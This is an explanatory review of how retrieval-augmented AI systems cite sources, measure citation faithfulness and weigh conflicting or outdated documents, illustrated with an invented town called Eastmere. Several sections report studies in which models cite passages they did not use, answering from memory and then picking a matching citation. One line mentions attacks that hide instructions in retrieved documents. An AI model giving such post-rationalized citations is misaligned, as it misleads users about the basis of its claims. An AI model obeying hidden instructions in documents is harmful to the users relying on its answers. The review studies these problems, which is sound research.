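The system cuts the pages into short passages in advance. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) used passages of 100 tokens, each starting with the page's title. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used passages of 100 words, partly because people can check short passages more easily. But cutting can separate a sentence from the words that explain it. If a page opens with "Eastmere Gazette, 4 May 2019", only the first passage keeps that date, and a later one about "the mayor" and "the harbour" may not show which Eastmere it concerns. The software therefore needs to store the page's title, address and date with every passage.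 Without them, the model can give outdated answers or confuse sources.

The system turns the question into one or more search queries. A question about the mayor's political party might take two searches, one for the mayor's name and one for that person's party. If the first search returns Ada Brandt, the second will find Brandt's party, and the answer will be consistent but outdated. Huang (2026) warns in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, that a mistaken name at an intermediate step can direct all later searches to the wrong subject.

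Next, the system ranks the passages. Wallat and colleagues' system found 30 candidates with BM25, reordered them with a more precise method and gave the model the top five. In the Eastmere collection, 440 pages contain the words "The mayor of Eastmere is", so a word search can hardly distinguish them. If it picked five of them at random, all five would name Brandt in 62 percent of cases, and the model would then not receive Tomas Reil's name, even though 40 pages contain it.

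Sometimes no retrieved passage contains the answer. In one of Gao and colleagues' question sets, the top five passages covered only 56.8 percent of the answers. When the answer is missing, the model has to abstain or answer from what it learned in training, and such an answer may be invented or outdated.

The software puts the numbered passages and the question in a prompt. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, instructed four models to use only the passages provided, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The models abstained on 15 to 52 percent of the questions. If the prompt contains passages about both Eastmeres, the model may still combine them, as Chiang and Lee found with people who share a name.

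Finally, the model writes "Tomas Reil is the mayor of Eastmere" and adds the number of a passage, which the software turns into a link. The software can easily prevent links to nonexistent documents by rejecting any number that matches no passage. The model can still add a detail that none of the passages contain, or cite the wrong passage.

### Scoring the citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define citation recall and citation precision as follows:

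recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the outside world

precision = (F + P) / all citations

F is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when no single citation fully supports the statement but its citations together do.

Here is an invented answer with four statements and five citations:

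| Statement | Cited passage | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reil has been mayor of Eastmere since 2023. | A: the council's page about Reil | Full |
| | B: a 2017 profile of Ada Brandt | None |
| Reil succeeded Brandt, who took office in 2016. | C: a 2023 report that Reil succeeded Brandt | Partial |
| | D: a 2016 report that Brandt took office | Partial |
| Reil plans to rebuild the harbour. | E: a page about the other Eastmere | None |
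| Reil was born on 14 June. | No citation | None |

The citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 50 percent. Passage A counts towards F, and C and D count towards P, so precision is 3/5, or 60 percent. A checker who didn't notice that passage E is about another town would report 75 percent recall and 80 percent precision.

A checker who ignored dates could likewise give an outdated answer full marks on both measures.

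Liu and colleagues paid people to judge whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. Gao and colleagues automated this judgment with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text implies another. Their benchmark, ALCE, also measures whether answers are correct and fluent, because a system can get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top retrieved passage and citing it.

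Some benchmarks instead compare citations with a list of passages that annotators marked as correct. This penalises a model for citing a different passage that contains the same fact. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined 200 questions from MMDocRAG, one such benchmark. For 28 percent of the questions they could assess, a passage outside the list was enough to establish a required fact.

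When Yuan and colleagues gave credit for equivalent passages, 11 percent of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger systems reversed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th place, while a version of Qwen2.5 that the benchmark's developers had trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th. The original score had favoured systems that cited every copy of a fact. A language model made the annotations, although two people independently checked a sample and mostly agreed.

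### Four ways to attach citations

A model can write its citations while it answers, as Khan and Bhuyan's prompt requires. This needs no extra step, but the model predicts the citation numbers just as it predicts any other text.

Software can also search for supporting passages after the model has written its answer. Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches using an early version of ChatGPT. When the model saw five passages and cited them as it wrote, citation recall was 73.6 percent and precision was 72.5 percent. When it answered without seeing any passages and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, both were 26.7 percent. The answers were almost as accurate, scoring 38.3 compared with 40.4. But the two setups differed both in when the citations were added and in whether the model saw passages before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect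 of either.

*A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a fairer test, in which only the citations changed. Large models wrote answers with citations, and then a much smaller Granite model, trained to add citations, replaced the original citations with its own.

| Model that wrote the answer | Its own citations: recall / precision | Granite's citations: recall / precision |
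|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% / 58.1% | 54.8% / 65.9% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 62.2% / 62.5% | 54.3% / 69.5% |

The separate step left more statements without full support, but a larger share of its citations were useful. A system can also revise an answer when it finds no support for it. RARR, a method from 2023, searches for evidence about a finished draft and edits the unsupported parts, although Huang notes that these edits can change the draft's meaning.

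Another approach first selects useful sentences from the passages and groups those that belong together, then writes each sentence of the answer from one group. Huang points out that this preserves a trace from each sentence to its sources. If the model is given only one group at a time, the other passages cannot influence that sentence, though the model's parametric knowledge still can. If the system wrongly groups the harbour at one Eastmere with the mayor of the other, the resulting sentence may mix up the two places even though its trace correctly leads to both pages.

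In the strictest method, the model outputs only a passage number and the positions where the quotation starts and ends, and a program copies the original text. This rules out invented or altered wording. But an exact quotation can still be outdated, and readers may not know whose claim it is if the program leaves out the speaker.

Copying can also make answers less useful. In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people rate four commercial search engines, and the engines with higher citation precision seemed less helpful to them (a correlation of −0.96). The researchers suspect this is because some engines copied or closely paraphrased web pages. Copied text is usually supported by its source, but it may not fit the question.

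### Supporting and faithful citations

Suppose a model already has Reil's name in its weights and the system also retrieves the council's page. The model answers "Tomas Reil" and cites the page. The text would be the same whether the model read the name there or produced it from memory and then picked a matching page.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions:

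- The document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document causally affected the statement.

Faithfulness therefore combines corroborative and contributive attribution. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a citation to match.

The difference matters when the page and the model's memory differ. If the council replaces the page with one that names Reil's successor as mayor, a model relying on memory may still answer "Reil" and cite the new page.

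To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion weights, answer questions with citations. They then copied a short statement from each answer into another document and asked the question again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases if that document was chosen at random, and in 57 percent if it was relevant but previously uncited.

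Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B, adding four words from the model's answer to a passage it had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still in the prompt.

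The citation moved in this way for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3 percent on a set based on other web pages. These rates may be so much lower partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every statement, including those that did not reappear with the planted words. They also used a different model and retrieval system.

They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model, and the third was slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

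These tests show that shared words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that its answer came from memory. Qwen may well have read Ledger's name in the article and then cited the wrong passage. The planted words also mean that the cartoon passage does slightly support the answer.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant sentence or a similar one about something else. They then used activation patching to exchange internal states between the two runs and measured whether the model was more likely to start a citation or end the sentence.

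Whether the model cited a document depended strongly on the same name appearing in both the document and the question. Changing the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or prevent a citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites.

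Their design probably made this result more likely, because the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed mainly in the names they contained. A sentence about Uganda that does not mention its capital would be a harder test. Still, a model that relies on matching names would have trouble with Eastmere, since pages about both towns match the question.

### Changing a fact in the retrieved passages

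In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether a model had used the retrieved passages. They took a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original, which was no longer anywhere in the prompt, had used its memory.

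The table shows the results for the four larger models. The last two columns give the share of statements with a citation.

| Model | Statements from memory | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

A citation was therefore no evidence that a model had used the passages. Two smaller Qwen models answered from memory less often, in 1.2 and 6.5 percent of cases, but one left out most of its citations and the other left out many.

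The rates depend on how implausible the false number is. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 4.6 percent when a year was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3 percent when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the answer from Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model, gave the false number but also included the original and a statement that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these answers as based on the passages, but people who judged a sample often disagreed.

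The test also creates a disagreement between the passage and the model's memory that normally would not exist. A model that follows an altered passage might have answered from memory if the passage had been correct, so the rates don't directly measure how often models answer from memory in ordinary use. The rates also cover only statements with numbers.

Abbas and colleagues then checked whether a natural language inference model could identify which statements came from memory. It did no better than guessing, even when it was given only the cited passage. They attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with their answers. But in this experiment the cited passage contained a different number from the answer, which a good checker should have detected, so the poor result is partly due to the checker. In ordinary use, where the passage contains the correct number, even a perfect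 support check could not show whether the language model had used the passage.

The best signal compared the model's predictions for the number with and without the passages. It reached an average AUROC of 0.79, but it mainly detected whether the model already knew the fact. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without the passages in 220 cases, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of them. Across the models, at most 45 percent of the statements that the signal flagged came from memory, so most warnings based on it would be wrong.

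### Removing parts of the context

Another way to find out what an answer depended on is to remove parts of the prompt and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a widely used method for this. It treats each sentence of the retrieved text as a possible source and works in three steps:

1. It removes a random selection of the sentences, usually about half, and repeats this with different selections.
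2. For each selection, it has the model compute the probability p of the original statement.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from the sentences that remained.

The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Each v is 1 if its sentence remained and 0 if not, w is the sentence's score, and b is a constant. The left side converts the probability to a number with no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear formula better. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This reduces the computation needed. In one example, 32 selections were enough for a text of 98 sentences, though that still required 32 extra runs of the model.

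Suppose only one retrieved sentence names Reil as mayor. The model gives "Reil" a probability of 0.95 with that sentence and 0.10 without it. The left side of the formula is then 2.94 with the sentence and −2.20 without it, so the sentence gets a score of about 5.1.

In tests with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest usually affected the answer at least as much as those chosen by simpler methods, such as looking at the model's attention. ContextCite can also reveal attacks that hide instructions in a document to manipulate the answer. When the researchers tested such attacks, it ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time.

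The method handles repeated facts poorly. If two sentences name Reil and either is enough for a probability of 0.95, removing one has no effect. A linear fit to all four combinations of keeping or removing the two sentences gives each a score of about 2.6, half the score when only one sentence names Reil.

Yuan and colleagues found this in real documents, where reports often repeat a chart's numbers in the text or summary. When a copy was present, ContextCite gave the officially correct location about a third of the score it would otherwise have given. They also hid parts of the documents from four models. Between 41 and 56 percent of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid the official location but became wrong when they hid every copy they had annotated. Testing one location at a time would have missed that these answers depended on the document. These percentages come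 from only 25 to 32 questions per model.

Hiding every copy of the fact shows that the answer depends on it being somewhere in the text, but not which copy the answer came from.

Abbas and colleagues found that removing passages is a poor way to tell whether a model's answer came from memory or from the text it was given. On the statements from Qwen2.5 7B, ContextCite, which uses removal, had an AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. When a passage is removed, the model may still produce the same answer from another passage or from memory. Replacing a fact in the passage is more informative because the model's answer can then match either the replacement or the original, but it requires knowing which fact to replace and running the model again for each one.

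### What The Attribution Blind Spot detects

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of memory in a model's internal states. The blind spot is that when memory and a retrieved document lead to the same text, nobody can tell from the output which one the model used. They call their method Computational Reality Monitoring, after the psychological term.

The method runs the model once with a document in the prompt and once without it. At selected layers, it measures how far the document shifts the model's internal state at the last token along a particular direction, which gives one number per layer. A simple classifier uses these numbers and some measures of how the output changed to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

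Yu and colleagues tested nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on 250 short Wikipedia passages. They treated passages from before March 2017 as training data and passages from after February 2018 as new. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models, while methods based only on the probability of the text reached 0.55 to 0.60. Almost all the useful information came from the models' internal states.

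The classifier therefore predicts whether a document was probably in the training data, not whether the model used its memory of that document. A model can take an answer from the prompt even if the prompt contains a document it was trained on. It can also answer from memory when the document is new, if other training documents contained the same fact. Yu and colleagues state that the method cannot show which source any single answer came from, because it finds only average differences between groups of documents.

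Suppose the system retrieves the council's page about Reil, which was also in the training data. A correct classifier would mark the page as familiar whether the model took Reil's name from the retrieved copy or from its training. If the council published a new page after training, the classifier should mark it as unfamiliar, although the model could still take Reil's name from the 40 older pages in its training data.

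Even the evidence about familiarity has a weakness, because the older and newer Wikipedia passages differ in date as well as in whether they were in the models' training data. The classifier may therefore partly detect newer subjects. When Yu and colleagues chose new passages on similar topics, the AUROC for three models remained between 0.73 and 0.92, but the passages still differed in date. The method also worked on a collection of books but did no better than guessing on another Wikipedia dataset, which Yu and colleagues attribute to how that dataset divides familiar from new text.

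To use the signal as a test of where an answer came from, researchers would need answers whose origin they already know, for example from forcing the model to use either its memory or the document. One way to produce such answers is to alter facts in the passages, as Abbas and colleagues did.

### A record for each claim

A link at the end of a sentence leaves out much of what a reader needs to check it. The page may have changed since the system retrieved it, the relevant sentence may be hard to find, and the model may have worked out part of the claim itself. A fuller record would list these details for every claim. For the statement "Reil has been mayor for about three years", it might contain the following:

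| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Passage | "Tomas Reil, mayor since 2023", with its position on the page |
| Document | Eastmere council, with the page's address and publication date |
| Version | A stored copy of the text, or a code calculated from it that changes if the text changes |
| Retrieval time | 5 December 2026, 09:14 |
| Inference | 2026 − 2023 = 3 |
| Evidence of use | With "2023" changed to "2021", the model answered "about five years" |

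The publication date and the retrieval time need separate fields because a system can retrieve a page seven years after it was published. The version matters when a page's contents can change but its address stays the same. If the council later updates the page to name a new mayor, the stored copy will still show what the model received. When a page contains a reported claim, the record should also include who made it.

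Copies of a document need a link to the original that software can find. Huang notes that several retrieved passages may come from a single article, so five citations can amount to one source. A system should take this into account when choosing between conflicting documents.

The inference field separates what a source contains from what the model concluded. Readers can quickly check the subtraction in this example and see that the claim will go out of date even if the page never changes. The field would also expose some cases where the system confuses sources. To claim that Reil will rebuild a harbour, the system would have to record the inference that the Eastmere on one page is the same town as the Eastmere on another, which a reader could then reject.

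*CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, includes a simple classification that could help fill in such records. It sorts each sentence of an answer by whether it repeats the user's question, has support in the retrieved text, follows only from earlier sentences of the answer, or comes from the model's own knowledge. However, a sentence belongs in the last group only if it fits none of the others, so a fact that the model remembered counts as retrieved if it also appears in a retrieved passage.

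A provenance record should keep evidence that the model used a passage separate from evidence that the passage supports the answer. Software can automatically record the passage, its version and the retrieval time for every answer. Testing whether the model used the passage requires running the model again with altered text, so a system might do this only for important claims and mark use as "not tested" for the rest.

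## Judging which source to trust

Even a source with a complete provenance record can be wrong, or out of date like a 2019 article that names Ada Brandt as mayor of Eastmere. A system therefore has to assess its sources and choose between them when they disagree. Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for a disagreement between retrieved documents, or between a document and the model's parametric knowledge.

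Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, put about 1,000 questions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without ten passages from Google Search. For 19.2 percent of the questions, only one of the two answers was right. In these conflicts, the answer from memory was right 47.4 percent of the time and the answer from the search results 52.6 percent. Always trusting the search results would therefore have worked only slightly better than always ignoring them.

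### Signals of reliability and where they enter

The Eastmere pages illustrate the main signals that a system can use, and how each can mislead.

| Signal | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The town council should know who the mayor is | A good publisher's old pages stay online |
| Author | A reporter attended the election count | Many pages name no author |
| Date | A page from 2024 can report the 2023 election | The date may be the day a crawler collected the page |
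| Independence | Two reporters each checked the result | Copied pages often omit where the text came from |
| Agreement | 400 pages name Brandt | All of them date from before the election |

The simplest way to use these signals is to filter out weak sources before the search. A health service might let its chatbot search only documents that its staff have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) notes that an approved collection cannot cover every question, while open web search finds material on almost anything, but of uneven quality.

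Ranking weights are less drastic. The method in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps every document and multiplies its similarity to the question by a reliability value for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

Suppose a forum post has a similarity of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.4, while the council's page has 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives the post 0.36 and the council's page 0.63, so the council's page ranks first even though the post's wording is closer to the question. In a test on 120 health documents, weighting by reliability retrieved fewer low-credibility documents. But the test gave the software each document's source type in advance, and people who publish false health advice rarely label it as false.

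A system can also pass on the documents with labels such as "Eastmere council, 2024" for the model to weigh. This preserves the most information but helps only if the model uses the labels well.

Finally, software can change the model's attention. Huang describes one method that strengthens attention to marked passages and another that hides words a classifier labels unreliable. Hiding words is riskier because the model cannot recover them if the classifier is wrong. Huang recommends testing such methods on cases where the emphasised passage is the false one.

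### How models rank kinds of source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, favour when nothing else distinguishes two claims. Each prompt contained two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers also invented the sources (government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users), so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real people or newspapers.

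The measure is the change in an answer's probability when the prompt names the sources:

preference = P(answer A | sources named) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50 percent when no sources are given, and 65 percent when A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders because models also tend to favour a particular position in the order.

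The models largely agreed on a ranking, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and all 13 preferred a claim with any source to one without. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had only weak effects.

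Repetition could reverse this order. The researchers set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

| Social media side of the prompt | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when one user's table appeared twice, but they kept the government's answer when a single table named two users. The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people supported it. A sensible reader would give weight to a second user, who may have independent evidence, but not to a repeat of the first user's table.

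Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, to ignore repetition. They kept one copy of the model unchanged and adjusted another to reduce this loss:

loss = 0.2 × D(original without repetition, adjusted without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original without repetition, adjusted with repetition)

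D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term keeps the adjusted model close to the original on ordinary prompts. The second trains it to answer a prompt that contains a repeated table the way the original would answer it without the repetition.

The training used only newspapers and individuals as sources, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The training, combined with a prompt to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 percent when one claim came from a government agency and the other had no source. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. When the other claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3 percent.

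This suggests that developers can train a model not to favor a claim just because it is repeated, at least with short tables and two possible answers. But the method preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, so it would not correct a model that ranked the wrong sources highest.

### Recognising a poor source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* measures whether models disregard sources that they have instructions to ignore. Its documents describe invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, each with a matching label. It has three tasks:

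- Decline to answer when only an unreliable document contains the answer.
- Give the reliable document's answer when an unreliable one contradicts it.
- Summarise a subject from one reliable and one unreliable document, leaving out facts that only the unreliable one contains.

The table shows how often models from mid-2025 failed when the unreliable document was a rambling text of unknown origin. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was written in the style of *Britannica*.

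| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 96.2% | 99.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Resolve a contradiction | 32.5% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Write a summary | 40.2% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 26.8% | 42.2% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best at resolving contradictions and the worst at the other two tasks. This may be because a model has to choose between documents that contradict each other but can include facts from both in a summary.

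When the weaker document imitated Reddit, it influenced between 57 and 87 percent of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. This is less clearly a failure, because the benchmark classifies Reddit as potentially trustworthy.

The models could usually identify the better source. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that it should use the document only if another one confirmed its contents. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

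Newer models have similar weaknesses in other tests. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5, using the names of 132 real news sites. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that one of the sites had given a figure between a third of the true value and three times the true value, and recorded how far the model changed its answer.

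The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites in 51 to 52 percent of comparisons. Chance would give 50 percent, and a model that always gave more weight to reliable sites would reach 100 percent. A site's popularity affected the models about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at accepting figures closer to the truth, but no better at taking the source into account.

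The kinds of source being compared may explain why this seems to conflict with the consistent order that Schuster and colleagues found. A model can tell a government agency from an anonymous user by their names. Two news sites can have equally respectable names, so the model needs information about their records to choose between them.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site before answering, the models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with a composite of established reliability ratings. How much a model changed its answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating of the site, but at only 0.09 with the established one. Models therefore misjudge some sites and do not fully act on their own judgements.

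The content of a document can also mislead a model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source sometimes supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the problem at least 95 percent of the time. In the discussion, however, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as adding valid ones did.

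A prompt that listed the exact checks to make did not solve this. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the source in question), Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its reliance on valid statistics also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, though the prompt lowered this model's trust in the impossible statistics more. Other models responded less well, and a real user would not know which errors to list.

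### Reliable documents that have expired

An error-free document from an excellent source can still lead to a wrong answer if the facts have changed since it was written. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 changes in official guidance in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a precedent that for four decades had required judges to defer to federal agencies.

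They first asked each model about the current position without any documents. They then added an outdated document and counted how many of the correct answers became wrong:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

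These rates are partly due to the prompt, which introduced the document as the "most current" one and included an instruction to follow it over prior knowledge. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, an outdated document still overturned 37 percent of Qwen 7B's correct medical answers and 30 percent of Llama 8B's. Better knowledge did not prevent the problem in GPT-5.5, which answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents. A single outdated document overturned 74 of those answers.

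The researchers examined the layers of the two smaller models to see where the document takes effect. It hardly changed how strongly the models favoured the current answer over the old one in the first half of the layers, but support for the current answer fell sharply in the second half. Pushing Qwen's internal state back towards the current answer restored it in at most 2 of 14 medical cases, so this was not a practical remedy.

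Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can tell that a document has expired. They took 50 changes with known dates and showed each old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with a question dated after it. The table shows how much less often the model gave the old answer at the later date. A perfect score is 100 points.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
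|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The larger models used an explicit expiry date almost perfectly but made little use of the source and question dates alone. The dates of a 2015 guideline and a 2024 question are not enough to determine whether the guideline has been replaced, so the model must already have that information.

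Activation patching confirmed that the larger models were using the question's date. Swapping the two runs' internal states at that date largely reversed their preference between the old and new answers, while swapping them at the document's date had almost no effect. Some of the attention heads involved also helped compare ordinary numbers, so the models apparently treat an expiry date like any other threshold.

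The researchers also tried ranking retrieved documents by both relevance and recency, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen 7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the list.

A system that held the Eastmere Gazette's 2019 article would therefore do better to store "Brandt, mayor from 2016 to 2023" than only the publication date. The article would no longer contradict a newer page about Tomas Reil, because the two describe different years, and the system could still rate the Gazette as reliable. But somebody has to supply the end date, which the article could not have included in 2019.

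### Keeping remembered and retrieved accounts apart

The Astute RAG method of Wang and colleagues uses a model's memory as a check on the documents, and the documents as a check on its memory. It works in three steps:

1. Before it sees any documents, the model writes down what it remembers about the question, or nothing if it has no reliable information.
2. The software combines this text with the retrieved passages and labels each one as the model's own memory or as external. The model groups the passages that agree, separates those that conflict and sets aside irrelevant ones.
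3. The model proposes an answer for each group, compares the groups' reliability and chooses one answer.

In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory wrongly gave Zachary Levi, while four retrieved documents gave the right answer, Jason Lee. The model put the two answers in separate groups, marked the conflict between its memory and the external sources, and selected Lee.

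Across four sets of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 54.5 percent of the time without retrieval, 55.5 percent with ordinary retrieval and 61.7 percent with Astute RAG. When memory and retrieval led to different answers and one was correct, Astute RAG chose the correct one about 80 percent of the time.

The labels contributed little. In a separate comparison, removing them lowered overall accuracy from 59.2 to 58.6 percent and slightly raised it on one of the four question sets. Most of the gain probably comes from writing out what the model remembers and grouping the passages. The labels mark only whether a passage came from memory or from a search, and don't include its publisher or date.

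The method can also count one source as two. If the model learned "Brandt" from a Gazette article and the search returns that same article, the model's memory and the document agree, but both come from one source. Huang warns that several accounts written by a model may likewise repeat a single memorised error.

### Reporting a disagreement

Sometimes the best answer describes the conflict instead of settling it. Measures such as FActScore do not reward this, because they accept a claim if any document supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, also split an answer into claims, but compare each claim with every document separately. A document can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. They then calculate two scores:

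conflict count = claims with both support and contradiction / all claims

conflict ratio = average over claims of contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose a search returns four pages that name Brandt and one that names Reil, and all five describe Eastmere as a town with a mayor. An answer with two claims, "Eastmere has a mayor" and "the mayor is Ada Brandt", has a conflict count of 1/2 and a conflict ratio of 0.1, the average of 0 and 1/5. Lower scores are better. An answer such as "older pages name Brandt, but a newer one names Reil" would score zero if the software treated it as one claim, because every page supports part of it and partial support counts as support.

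The software correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence in 93 percent of 2,293 test cases. Asking models to write balanced reports made little difference. For GPT-5.4 mini, the conflict count fell from 51.3 to 50.2 percent. This may be partly due to the measure, because a report can score worse for stating each side's view in a separate sentence.

Telling a model about the conflicts and having it answer again helped more. On TruthfulQA, this raised the accuracy of four models by 1.0 to 4.1 points over ordinary retrieval, and by 0.8 to 2.2 points over a prompt that only asked them to use the evidence carefully.

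ConflictScore treats every document as equally reliable, so Liu and colleagues also tried having a model first rate how trustworthy each document was. Accuracy rose from 85.03 to 85.19 percent, about one more correct answer in every 600 questions, which could easily be chance. The trial involved only one model and one test, so it shows little about what better ratings could achieve.

### Copied pages and correct minorities

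How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether the sources are independent. Suppose a council's page is right 95 percent of the time and a forum post 70 percent of the time, a question has two possible answers, and neither is more likely at the outset. The odds in favour of the council's answer are 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. One post favours the other answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1. If four people independently posted the same answer, their odds multiply:

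2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 ≈ 30

The four posts then outweigh the council, and their answer has a probability of about 61 percent. If three of them copied the first, their combined odds stay at 2.3 to 1 and the probability falls to 11 percent. A system that cannot recognise copies could therefore choose the wrong answer even with perfect reliability ratings.

Deleting duplicate text can help, but Schuster and colleagues point out that this is harder in real collections than in their tables, and that software should consider the source before doing it. Two election officials might publish the same result in the same words because both checked it. A rewritten article, on the other hand, may look new but still depend on the original. A provenance record that links copies to their originals would help, and a system should count pages of unknown origin as weaker confirmation.

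It is harder to recognise when a minority of sources is correct. On the day after the election in Eastmere, one page might name Reil and 400 name Brandt. The dates explain this disagreement, so the system can follow the single page. Other disagreements have no such simple explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, a model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the software pointed out conflicting evidence, the model changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages stated that chewing was illegal too.

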